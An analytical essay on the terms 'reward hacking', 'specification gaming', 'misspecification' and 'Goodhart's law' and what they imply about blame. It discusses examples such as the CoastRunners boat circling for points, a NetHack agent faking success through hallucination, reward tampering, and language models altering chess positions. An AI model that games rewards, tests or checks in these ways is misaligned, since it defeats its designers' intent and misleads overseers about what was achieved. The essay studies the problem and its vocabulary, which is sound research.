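# What "reward hacking", "specification gaming", "misspecification" and "Goodhart's law" imply about agency and blame

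## One failure described in four ways

Many AI systems learn by trying things, receiving a score, and changing so as to score higher later. Sometimes the score rises but the thing people cared about doesn't happen. Researchers commonly call this reward hacking, specification gaming, misspecification or Goodhart's law. Hacking and gaming are things a system does. Misspecification is a mistake by whoever wrote the scoring rule, and Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, concerns a weakness of measures in general. A writer who picks one of these names therefore hints, perhaps unintentionally, at who or what went wrong. The usual example, a boat in a video game, is simple enough to show what each name adds to the facts.

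### The boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes training programs to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for completing the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems on racing games.

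The trained boat circled widely in an isolated lagoon instead of racing, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats, and going the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

According to OpenAI's first-hand account, the points were the game's own score, but *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a later post from the AI company DeepMind, described them as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. The difference matters a little for blame. Someone who adds a bad shaping reward has written a faulty rule, whereas someone who adopts the game's score has trusted a rule that other people wrote for human players, who already knew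 they were supposed to finish the race.

### How the boat learned to circle

The system learned the loop without anyone programming it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. The reward function, the rule that turns what happens into a number, was the game's score. The intended task, what the designers wanted done, was to finish the race. The score was a proxy for that task, a stand-in that a computer can easily measure. "Designer" here means anyone who chooses the reward, the training environment or the test, so the boat arguably had several, some at OpenAI and some at the company that made the game.

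Training changes the policy, a mapping from situations to actions. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes how this works for old Atari games. The situation is the last few frames on the screen, the action is a movement of the joystick, and the policy is a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. Those numbers start out random, so the system plays badly at first. As it plays, the learning algorithm adjusts the numbers so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. After enough rounds, the policy scores well. The word "policy" does not imply that the network plans or wants anything.

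Evolutionary search reaches a similar result by a cruder route, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested a version from the 1970s. Call the network's numbers θ. In each round the program makes 798 copies of θ and adds random noise ε to each, scaled by a fixed step size σ. Every copy plays one game. The program ranks the copies by score, keeps the noise from the best 50, and moves θ toward a weighted average of them:

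θ(new) = θ + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

The weights w are largest for the copies that scored best. Then the round starts again.

The game enters this formula only through the scores, so the procedure cannot detect when the score diverges from the intended task. The same is true of the kind of reinforcement learning used to train the boat. The two methods are more similar than they look. Chrabaszcz and colleagues showed that a more specialised evolutionary method, developed by OpenAI, follows the same kind of approximate gradient as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning are both forms of blind search that keep whatever scores well and represent no purpose of their own.

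Evolutionary algorithms have also found exploits like the one in the lagoon. Chrabaszcz's team ran their method on Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, records two bugs that the evolved players used. In one, the player lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it and scored points for the kill. The game didn't count the player's death as a lost life, so the player could repeat the trick. In the other, the player completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the game got stuck, the platforms blinked, and the score rose rapidly. Luck played a large part in the results. Three long training runs on Q\*bert with identical settings ended with average scores of roughly 263,000, 17,000 and 5,000.

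A neutral word for all of these behaviours is "exploit": something that raises the proxy score without achieving the intended task.

Language models also go through reinforcement learning, after they have learned to predict text. Developers have the model produce answers, score them, and adjust it toward the answers that score well. At first the scores came mostly from people who rated or compared answers, often with a second model trained to imitate their ratings. Guests on the podcast episode *How Does Claude 4 Think?* described a newer approach, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the training signal comes from checking the result. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. The startup Prime Intellect took an existing model with 32 billion parameters and trained it this way on further mathematics and coding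 problems, as Clark reported in *40B distributed training run*, an issue of his newsletter Import AI. Passing the tests is again a proxy for what people want, which is working code. Unlike the boat, which got pixels and points and was never told that there was a race, a language model usually receives its task in words.

### Four sentences about the boat

Each of the four names yields a description of what happened in the lagoon:

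- The boat hacked its reward: it collected points by a route that bypassed the race.
- The boat gamed the specification: it did what the scoring rule rewarded as written, and left the race unfinished.
- The designers misspecified the reward: they wanted a finished race and rewarded points.
- The score stopped tracking good racing once training pushed hard on it, as Goodhart's law would lead one to expect.

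All four descriptions are true, though the last assumes that the score tracked good racing beforehand, for example among human players. OpenAI's researchers made the same assumption and did not report checking it.

The sentences do describe different parts of what happened. The designers had misspecified the reward before the boat made its first turn, and the reward would have been misspecified even if the boat had never found the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a weaker learning algorithm may miss a loophole that a stronger one finds, and so may end up closer to what the designer intended. In that case the rule contains an error but nothing exploits it, so "hacked" and "gamed" don't apply.

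Writers mix the vocabularies freely. Within a few paragraphs, OpenAI's 2016 post attributes the failure to a misspecified reward function, describes the boat as subverting its environment, and calls the score an imperfect proxy. Clark (2025), who co-wrote that post, returned to the example in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech about the risks of advanced AI. He described the boat as "willing to keep setting itself on fire" to reach its goal, the high score. That description leaves out the designers' mistake and attributes a will to the boat, though Clark added that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware. The boat's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists "AI" as the main cause and "unintentional" as the intent. The entry deserves little weight because it also places the failure after deployment, which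 is odd for an internal experiment, but it does show that someone classifying the failure could see the AI as the cause.

### Subjects, verbs and suggestions

The four sentences differ partly in their grammar. The subject is the boat in "the boat hacked the reward" and the designers in "the designers misspecified it". The sentence "the measure broke down" mentions no person or machine.

The subject of a sentence tends to sound like the one doing something. The linguist David Dowty proposed in 1991 that when a verb has a subject and an object, the subject is the participant with more of the features of a typical agent. *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'* (Levin 2019) lists these features: taking part by choice, being sentient, causing a change in something else, moving in relation to it, and existing independently of the event. The subject of "assassinate" has all of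 these, while the subject of "see" is sentient but need not choose or cause anything. Some pairs of verbs describe the same situation with subject and object reversed, as when a child fears a dog and the dog frightens the child. Similarly, "the boat exploited the scoring rule" and "the scoring rule rewarded the boat's circling" describe the same behavior.

Readers also seem to make the reverse inference, from a noun's position in the sentence to its features. *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006) found that participants rated the subjects of sentences as more agent-like than the objects, even in nonsense such as "The rom mecked the zarg". This is good evidence that word order alone can suggest a doer. It is weaker evidence about blame, which participants weren't rating. People also know that lightning doesn't choose the tree it strikes, even when "lightning" is the subject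 of the sentence.

The verbs also imply different things about intent and blame. In everyday use, "hack" and "game" describe things people do on purpose. "Misspecify" suggests a mistake, and the noun "designers" implies that getting the specification right was their job. "Break down" describes something that happens to its subject, such as a car, and leaves open whether anyone's neglect caused it.

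In the study of meaning, a term's denotation is what it applies to, and its connotation is what else it suggests, including attitudes and associations. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can denote the same shopper's habits, but only "thrifty" is a compliment.

A rough test for telling a word's connotation from its denotation is to deny what the word suggests and see whether the sentence still makes sense. "The boat hacked its reward, though it had no idea what it was doing" makes sense, at least as AI researchers use the word, so the cunning in "hacked" is connotation. "The designers misspecified the reward, though the reward was exactly right" is a contradiction, so error is part of the denotation of "misspecified". Carelessness is only a connotation, because "They misspecified the reward, and nobody could have known" makes sense. The word "law" in "Goodhart's law" suggests that the failure was bound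 to happen and that no one in particular was at fault. One can accept the law and still say the designers should have seen the failure coming, so the absence of fault is also connotation.

### What people ask before they blame someone

Whether a suggestion of fault is deserved depends on what fault requires. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out the conditions that ordinary people apply. It is a psychological theory of how people blame, and it leaves open how they should.

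Blaming someone is different from judging that something bad has happened. A broken window is bad, but blame also requires someone to blame and grounds for blaming them. People can get away with calling an act wrong without explaining why, but they are expected to give a reason when they say that someone deserves blame.

Once people notice that an event has violated some norm, they ask, in roughly this order:

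1. Did an agent, a person or a group, cause it? If not, people may be angry or sad, but blame has no target.
2. Did the agent do it intentionally? In the everyday sense this takes a desire for the outcome, a belief that the act will lead to it, an intention to act, the skill to carry it out, and awareness of what one is doing.
3. If it was intentional, what were the reasons? Self-defence can remove most of the blame, and greed adds to it.
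4. If it was unintentional, did the agent have a duty to prevent it, and could the agent have done so? Being able to prevent something includes being able to foresee it.

Two kinds of knowledge therefore matter to blame, awareness of what one is doing and foresight of what might go wrong. The norm also has to apply to the agent, and the agent has to be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people don't blame infants.

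The researchers tested the order of the questions by giving participants short reports of bad events and letting them ask for whatever else they wanted to know. People asked about causes first, then about intention, then about reasons if the act was intentional. The pattern held when the researchers instead offered pieces of information and gave participants two seconds to accept or refuse each one. However, these experiments come from the researchers' own laboratory, and they concede that direct evidence on the role of duty is sparse because most studies use cases in which the duty is obvious. That gap is a problem for AI cases, because the argument for blaming a designer who meant no harm rests largely on duty and foresight.

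Barbara Spellman argued in a reply titled *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that people may go back and forth between judging blame and judging cause. If so, a name that hints at a culprit could affect what people then see as the cause.

The boat's movements caused the high score, but the boat can't be blamed because a mapping from pixels to steering can't understand a norm. The score can't be blamed either, because it is a rule inside a game and not an agent. OpenAI's researchers chose the score as the reward and plainly didn't intend the circling, so whether they are to blame depends on duty and foresight. It was their benchmark, and checking that it measured racing was presumably their job. They also knew that proxies can fail, since OpenAI's post refers readers to a research paper in which the company had already explored the general problem. But this is much less than knowing that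 three targets in one lagoon would reappear fast enough for circling to outscore racing.

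## What "reward hacking" implies

OpenAI's post referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which calls the general problem "reward hacking". The term joins a technical noun to a slang verb. Programmers and the general public use the verb differently, and the two uses suggest different things about the boat.

### Two senses of "hack"

Among programmers, a hack is a piece of improvised work. The word goes back to MIT's model railroad club. According to WGBH's *what the hack* (2017), the club's 1955 minutes record that a Mr. Eccles asked that "anyone working or hacking on the electrical system" turn the power off first. Peter Samson, a member, defined a hack in the club's 1959 dictionary as "an article or project without constructive end", according to History of Information's *Peter Samson Adds the Term Hacker to Underground Engineering and Computer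 Culture*. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives *hack* two nearly opposite meanings: a quick job that produces what is needed, but not well, and an incredibly good one that produces exactly what is needed. One of its definitions of *hacker* is a person who enjoys "creatively overcoming or circumventing limitations".

Most other people use "hacking" for breaking into computers. In *Antedating of "Hacking" and "Hack"*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, Shapiro traced this sense to a 1963 report from MIT about people who connected a computer to the telephone system and had it search for an outside line. The *Oxford English Dictionary* had dated the sense to 1982 and 1983. Shapiro no longer thinks the 1963 report refutes the usual story of a harmless origin, because the 1959 dictionary records an earlier, harmless sense. The Jargon File marks the break-in sense as deprecated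 and recommends "cracker" instead, but this has had little effect on how everyone else uses the word.

Both senses of "hacking" imply intention, even if a programmer sometimes intends only to play. The public's sense, breaking into a computer, also implies violating a rule that the computer's owner was entitled to set. It therefore includes two of the things people look for before they blame someone, a broken norm and an intention to break it. A programmer's hack only gets round a technical limitation, such as a shortage of memory, and other programmers may admire it.

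The boat fits neither sense well. No rule of the game forbade circling, and nobody has shown that the boat intended anything. The programmers' sense is closer, because the loop in the lagoon got a result in an unorthodox way. But a programmer's hack, however ugly, produces what is needed, and the boat earned points without finishing the race, so calling the loop a hack makes sense only if points were what the boat needed.

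### An accident with a clever solution

Amodei and colleagues classed reward hacking as a kind of accident, meaning that a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where in the process things went wrong, and put reward hacking under cases where the designer specifies the wrong objective. In their definition, the designer's written objective has some clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They therefore attributed the mistake to the designer, even though they called the solution clever.

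Amodei and colleagues' main example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it might make more messes. They also imagined an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, a bug that lets a program write more data into a piece of memory than the memory can hold, overwriting whatever is stored next to it. Intruders have long used such bugs to take over computers, so the example evokes a break-in, but Amodei and colleagues added that from the agent's point of view the overflow is simply how the environment works, and so exploiting it is "a valid strategy like any other".

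With that remark, reward hacking no longer implies a broken norm, since blind search responds only to the score. But other phrases in the paper imply intention again. The robot may "intentionally" create work, and a learning system "would like" to find any flaw in its reward that it can exploit. These phrases are probably shorthand, because the paper's explanation of why reward hacking happens doesn't depend on them.

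The explanation consists of six causes:

- The agent sees only part of what matters. The robot's reward depends on the messes its camera shows, so closing its eyes works.
- The more complicated a system is, the more likely it is that some bug affects the reward.
- Some rewards depend on abstract concepts that a neural network has to learn, and unusual inputs can make such a network badly wrong.
- A measure may go with success only until training pushes on it, which is Goodhart's law. Clean offices normally use more bleach, but a robot that earns reward for using bleach could pour it down the drain.
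- Part of the objective may feed on itself. A program that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still.
- Some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach could interfere with it, for instance with the sensor that counts a game's score.

Interfering with the sensor is something like a break-in, but pouring away bleach isn't, since the robot uses bleach and is rewarded for using it. None of the six cases requires the agent to understand that anyone would object.

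Amodei and colleagues also considered the view that a bad objective just shows that its designer was incompetent. They thought it more fruitful to look for general causes that make the right objective hard to choose. This is a good argument for researching those causes, but it doesn't settle who is to blame in a particular case. A mistake is easier to excuse when every designer faces the same difficulty. But once researchers have published a list of causes, designers can foresee more failures, and people can reasonably expect them to check for those causes.

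### Wireheading and perverse instantiation

The paper describes reward hacking as a generalisation of the older term "wireheading". In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the reward centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed a lever to stimulate themselves and lost interest in food, water and sleep. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), applied the idea to machines under the name "counterfeit utility" and compared it with forged money and cheating in exams. One of his examples is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. The program rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so its own rating rose sharply. Yampolskiy did use the verb "hack", but for students who break into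 school computers to change their grades, and for future systems that defeat their own security.

Everitt and Hutter still used the term "wireheading" in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which appeared a month before *Concrete Problems*. They modelled it as a "self-delusion" function that maps the true reward to the reward the agent observes. The simplest example is a sensor that the agent has altered to always report 1.

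Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) already used a broader term, "perverse instantiation". An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Perverse instantiation*, defines it as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to the book, gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial muscles. The guide treats wireheading as a special case, in which the goal is to maximise a reward signal and the AI manipulates the signal directly. So most of the idea was in print two years before *Concrete Problems*. The phrase "reward hacking" seems to date from 2016, though it could have appeared earlier in a talk or blog post.

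The older terms, "wireheading" and "self-delusion", make the agent sound less guilty than "reward hacking" does. A wireheaded rat resembles an addict more than a thief, and someone else put the electrode in. A self-deluded agent is mistaken, whereas a hacker understands the system, perhaps better than its owner does. Still, there was a good reason to want a new term, because wireheading in the strict sense requires interference with the reward signal, and the boat never touched its score counter. Some writers have instead broadened "wireheading". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) introduces it as increasing a reward signal without a corresponding improvement on the intended task, which would cover the boat.

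### A definition without a deed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It involves two reward functions, the proxy and a "true" reward that scores what people actually want, together with a set of policies. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, which is the total reward it earns on average. The two rewards are hackable, relative to the set, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

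J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the expected score and lowers the expected true value. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Some made-up values for the boat show how this works:

| Policy | Points (proxy) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0 | 0 |
| Racing | 100 | 1 |
| Circling | 120 | 0 |

If the boat can only idle or race, the points are an unhackable proxy, because racing is better than idling in both points and true value. If it can also circle, the points become hackable, because switching from racing to circling gains 20 points and loses all the true value. If the boat can idle or circle but can't race, perhaps because the course is blocked, it still circles and scores 120, but the points are unhackable again because no available policy has more true value than circling.

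Hackability is a relation between two rewards and a set of policies. It can't be a feature of the boat's behavior, because the boat moves in exactly the same way in the last two cases. The definition doesn't include any act, intention or designer, though someone has to decide what the true reward is.

Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that only two kinds exist, both uninteresting: a reward that gives every policy the same return, and a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. (Their abstract mentions only the first.) The proof covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, when the set contains all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random. The same is true when the set contains only policies with nearly the best score, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

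The boat example shows why randomness matters. Suppose a designer notices the lagoon and cuts the payoff for circling to 60 points. If idling, racing and circling are the only policies, the points are now unhackable. Racing is best on both measures, and circling beats idling on points but ties with it on true value, which the definition allows. Then add a policy that tosses a coin at the start, races on heads and idles on tails. On average it earns 50 points and a true value of 0.5. Switching from this policy to circling raises the score to 60 but lowers the true value to 0, so the points are hackable again. Cutting the payoff to a smaller positive number doesn't help, because a boat that races with a small enough probability will earn fewer points than circling and still have a higher true value. Only a payoff of exactly zero works, because the points then rank every mixture of the three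 policies just as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues proved that other unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, such as all those that involve no randomness, as long as at least two of the policies differ in how often they visit situations and take actions. But whether a given proxy is unhackable can depend on small details. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its proxy gives one point per room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more points than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth 2.5 rather than 3.

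If almost every proxy is hackable, calling a proxy hackable doesn't show that its designer was careless. It doesn't excuse the designer either, because the definition is so strict that a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never produce either policy. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low score and a high true value. Skalse and colleagues admit that these matter much less, since a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, who constructed proxy rewards by hand, training led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Blame depends more on how likely training was to produce the exploit than on whether the proxy was hackable.

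A later definition takes some account of where training leads. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024 to start from a reference policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. The proxy is hackable if the best policy by the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If the coin-tossing boat is the reference and circling earns 120 points, the best policy by score is to circle, which is worth less than 0.5, so the points are hackable. If circling earns 60 points, the best policy is to race, and the points aren't hackable. Cutting the payoff therefore fixes the problem under this definition, but not under the stricter one.

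### Hacking or gaming

Skalse and colleagues' paper has two titles. The conference lists it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but the abstract there defines "reward hacking", and one figure labels proxies "gameable" while its caption calls them "hackable". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also swaps the words, using "reward gaming" in its summary of *Concrete Problems* where Amodei and colleagues wrote "reward hacking". People now also apply "reward hacking" to language models that cheat on tasks described to them in words, and *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes reserving the term for exploits that training reinforces.

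Every theorem would still hold if "hackable" were changed to "gameable", but the words suggest different things about rules. People can game a system while keeping to its rules, whereas hackers, in the public's sense, break them. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues made a similar distinction between reward gaming, in which an agent gets an inappropriately high reward without tampering, and reward tampering, in which it corrupts the process that produces the reward. Skalse and colleagues count both as reward hacking. They find the distinction imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour.

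They're right that their definition doesn't need the distinction, but judgements of blame sometimes do. If a developer has told a system to leave the scoring code alone, changing that code breaks a norm, whether or not the system can understand one. Nobody had given the boat such an instruction, and it left the score counter alone anyway, so "gaming" describes what it did a little better than "hacking".

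## What "specification gaming" implies

"Specification gaming" is narrower than "gaming" because it identifies the thing being gamed as a specification, a formal statement of what a system should achieve. The term became familiar through a list of exploits that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, posted in April 2018. Krakovna merged several earlier lists and invited readers to send in more examples. The list grew from 30 entries to more than three dozen by that August, when Simonite (2018) wrote about it for Wired, and to around 60 by April 2020.

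In Krakovna's original definition, a system games its specification when its solution literally satisfies the stated objective but doesn't solve the problem as the designer intended. Krakovna admitted that the category was somewhat vague, and meant it for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The boat qualifies because its score was excellent, whereas steering badly and coming last would only have been suboptimal.

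The word "clearly" leaves much to the judgement of whoever keeps the list. One entry, repeated in a Boing Boing post about the list, describes a program trained to recognise skin cancer that learned that lesions photographed next to a ruler were more likely to be malignant. A medical student who drew the same conclusion from those photographs would have learned the wrong lesson, but nobody would accuse the student of gaming anything.

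Krakovna and colleagues dropped the restriction in their 2020 post for DeepMind, defining specification gaming as any behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The skin cancer program fits this definition better than the first, since it did well on its training photographs without learning to recognise cancer.

### A rule, its author and a player

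An engineering specification states what a product has to do. If a builder meets it and the client still dislikes the result, the client is at fault for not writing a better one. "Gaming" implies a player who has read the rules and looks for a way to win that whoever wrote them didn't foresee. The full term suggests both a careless writer and a crafty player, and leaves open which of them to blame.

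Krakovna and colleagues offer two comparisons with opposite implications for blame. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food did too. Nobody games anything in that story, and the problem is the wish. The second comparison is to a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers. The student knows what homework is for, and most teachers would blame the student rather than the marking scheme. The boat is more like the power that granted Midas his wish than like the student, because it had no understanding of what the points were for.

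Some exploits also fit badly with the picture of a reader who takes a rule literally. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" to cover the reward, any extra rewards, the training environment, and even assumptions that never occurred to the designer. In one of their examples, a simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but a simulator bug let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They count the task as misspecified because it rested on false assumptions about the simulated physics. But nobody had written a rule about legs for the robot to take literally, and other programmers may well have introduced the bug. In discussing the list, Krakovna has distinguished the boat, which gamed the design of its reward, from the Q\*bert player that set the platforms blinking, which gamed the implementation.

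### The Lego brick and Move 37

Whether an exploit is a failure depends partly on what the experiment was for. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone developing a learning algorithm wants to know whether it can achieve the objective it is given, so an exploit is a good sign even though it uses a loophole. The same exploit is a problem for someone who wants the task done. The researchers attribute that problem to misspecification of the task, "rather than any flaw in the RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm".

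The main example is a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the brick. Picking up a brick and stacking it is difficult, so the arm flipped the red brick over, which left its bottom face on top. A fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Misspecification is a convincing diagnosis here because we can write down exactly what was missing.

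The claim is weaker as a generalization. If "specification" includes the environment and every unstated assumption, almost any exploit is a misspecification by definition. The algorithm is also a cause of the exploit, even if it is flawless, because a weaker one may miss the loophole.

The boat example also challenges the other half of the distinction, the idea that a loophole doesn't matter when the task is a benchmark. OpenAI was using the game as a benchmark, but one meant to measure racing. If circling counts as success, the benchmark rewards algorithms for finding the lagoon, and a researcher who wants to compare them as racers has as much reason to complain as someone who wants the race finished.

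AlphaGo's Move 37 is at the other extreme. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made the move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It was a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, and Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Silver called it a clear instance of creativity by a computer.

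Both the arm and AlphaGo found an unexpected way to do what their designers had rewarded. AlphaGo's designers, however, wanted it to win and rewarded it for winning. AlphaGo could also win only by legal moves, whereas Palisade Research later found language models altering the position in a chess game. Krakovna and colleagues place the brick and the move on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, from undesirable to desirable, and say they have no objective way to tell undesirable solutions from desirable ones.

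That is less worrying than it sounds for these two cases, because any of the designers could have told them apart at a glance. But they have no test that looks only at the system's behaviour and score, without asking what somebody wanted. It is harder when the designer hasn't decided what they want. Suppose the boat had found a narrow channel that cut off half the course. One designer might be delighted and another might block the channel, and either might have had no opinion until they saw the boat go through. Saying that the boat gamed the specification would then partly be a decision about what the specification should have been.

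### Gaming among people

People who game a system usually know what its rules are for. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) studies the targets the British government set for England's public health service in the early 2000s. The government published a star rating for each of about 600 organisations, and managers could lose their jobs over poor results. The paper defines gaming as "reactive subversion", which includes "hitting the target and missing the point" and letting performance slip where no target applies.

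They found plenty of it:

- Ambulances had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some of their times to under eight minutes.
- Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting the limit.
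- Patients admitted in an emergency had to be in a bed within 12 hours. Staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

The trolley case is the closest match for the Lego brick case, because both met the letter of the rule without serving its purpose. Altering the ambulance times, by contrast, is false reporting, which no reading of the target allows. "Gaming", when applied to people, therefore covers more than Krakovna's definitions do.

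Bevan and Hood sort the people who provide a service into four types. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" neither volunteer their failures nor disguise them. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate the data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example of a rational maniac is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients.

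The Lego arm doesn't belong to any of these types. It neither shares nor rejects its designers' goals, and it can't confess or conceal its failures. A manager who counts a trolley as a bed is blameworthy mostly for knowing why patients need beds and still putting the rating first. The word "gaming" suggests that the arm has the same kind of knowledge.

The hospital cases also show that whoever writes a rule can share the blame for gaming, even when the people gaming it know better. Much of the data came from the organisations being rated, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood mention the suspicion that ministers preferred not to find evidence that would undermine their reported successes. They also argue that targets can turn honest managers into gamers as they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Yet some of the improvement was probably real. The share of patients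 spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004, and auditors found evidence that patients were more satisfied. In a survey covering 2004–05, however, only 77 percent of patients said they had been seen within four hours, against an official figure of 96 percent.

An AI developer who profits from a high benchmark score has a similar reason not to examine it too closely. The researchers who trained the boat and those who trained the arm did examine their results, and published what they found.

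People sometimes disagree about whether something is gaming. The sociologist Malte Ziewitz did fieldwork with British consultants in search engine optimisation, which means getting websites to rank higher in search results. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021), a summary of the resulting 2019 study, begins with the American retailer J.C. Penney. In 2011 The New York Times exposed the company for raising its Google ranking with links from irrelevant pages, and Google pushed it far down the results. Other cases are less clear. Kozlowska asks whether it is acceptable to trade links but not to pay for them, and whether a struggling small business should have more latitude than a large retailer.

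Ziewitz concludes that talk of "gaming the system" wrongly sorts users into good and bad, when most of them are working out what is acceptable as they go along. In a later conference paper, *Interrupting Platforms*, Ziewitz writes that the consultants have helped both to maintain Google Search and to subvert it. Sax and Wang (2025) add in *From threat to opportunity* that gaming an algorithm, usually portrayed as a threat to platforms, can become a commercial service.

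Google writes the guidelines, runs the ranking and punishes violations, so accusing a website of gaming the ranking largely means accepting Google's view of what the ranking is for. Calling an AI exploit "gaming" likewise accepts the designer's view of the task. This is harmless when the task is stacking Lego, because no one else has a stake in it. It matters more for a system that people use. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic program that is rewarded for satisfying drivers and earns that reward by nudging them toward destinations that are easier to reach. A company might be content with that result, but the drivers would still have reason to complain.

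### Ingenuity and creativity

"Gaming" conveys some admiration as well as disapproval. The subtitle of the DeepMind post calls specification gaming "the flip side of AI ingenuity", and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* compares evolution to lawyers who find subtle loopholes. The collection defines creativity as producing something both original and effective, and notes that evolution lacks human foresight and intention. By this definition, a result can be creative even if no one had the idea for it. But whether something is effective depends on the purpose. Circling the lagoon is effective for getting points but useless for racing, so whether the boat was creative depends on which purpose someone chooses to count.

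Many of the exploits in the collection aren't very ingenious. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk by selecting for average speed over the ground. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained their speed by falling over. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs to faulty software, once made a sorting program always return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only that the output was in order. In both cases the exploit was simpler than the task, so it isn't surprising that a search found the exploit first.

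A better candidate for ingenuity comes from NetHack, a 1987 game set in a dungeon full of monsters. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, describes how researchers tried to train a system to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. They added a reward based on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress, and the trained system succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts, far more than they had expected.

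They examined its games and found that it never left the first level. It searched for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. In NetHack, hallucination makes every monster on the screen change its appearance at random. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as success.

A human player would need to know a lot to plan this, including how the check worked. Reinforcement learning only requires that the sequence happen and that reward follow. Dharna and colleagues similarly write that optimisation doesn't distinguish "between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". But their abstract describes the system as seeking out hallucinations "to feign success", and feigning requires an intention to mislead someone, which nothing in the story suggests.

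Praising the system can also make its designers look better, because losing to an ingenious opponent is less embarrassing than leaving a hole in a test. The older collection reasonably asks readers to give experimenters some leeway, arguing that people overestimate in hindsight how predictable a surprise was. Krakovna has noticed that people who hear of one exploit often reply that the designer could just close the loophole, and that this reply is less persuasive after 50 examples. But the argument for leeway depends on loopholes being hard to foresee, so it works just as well if the system that finds them is stupid.

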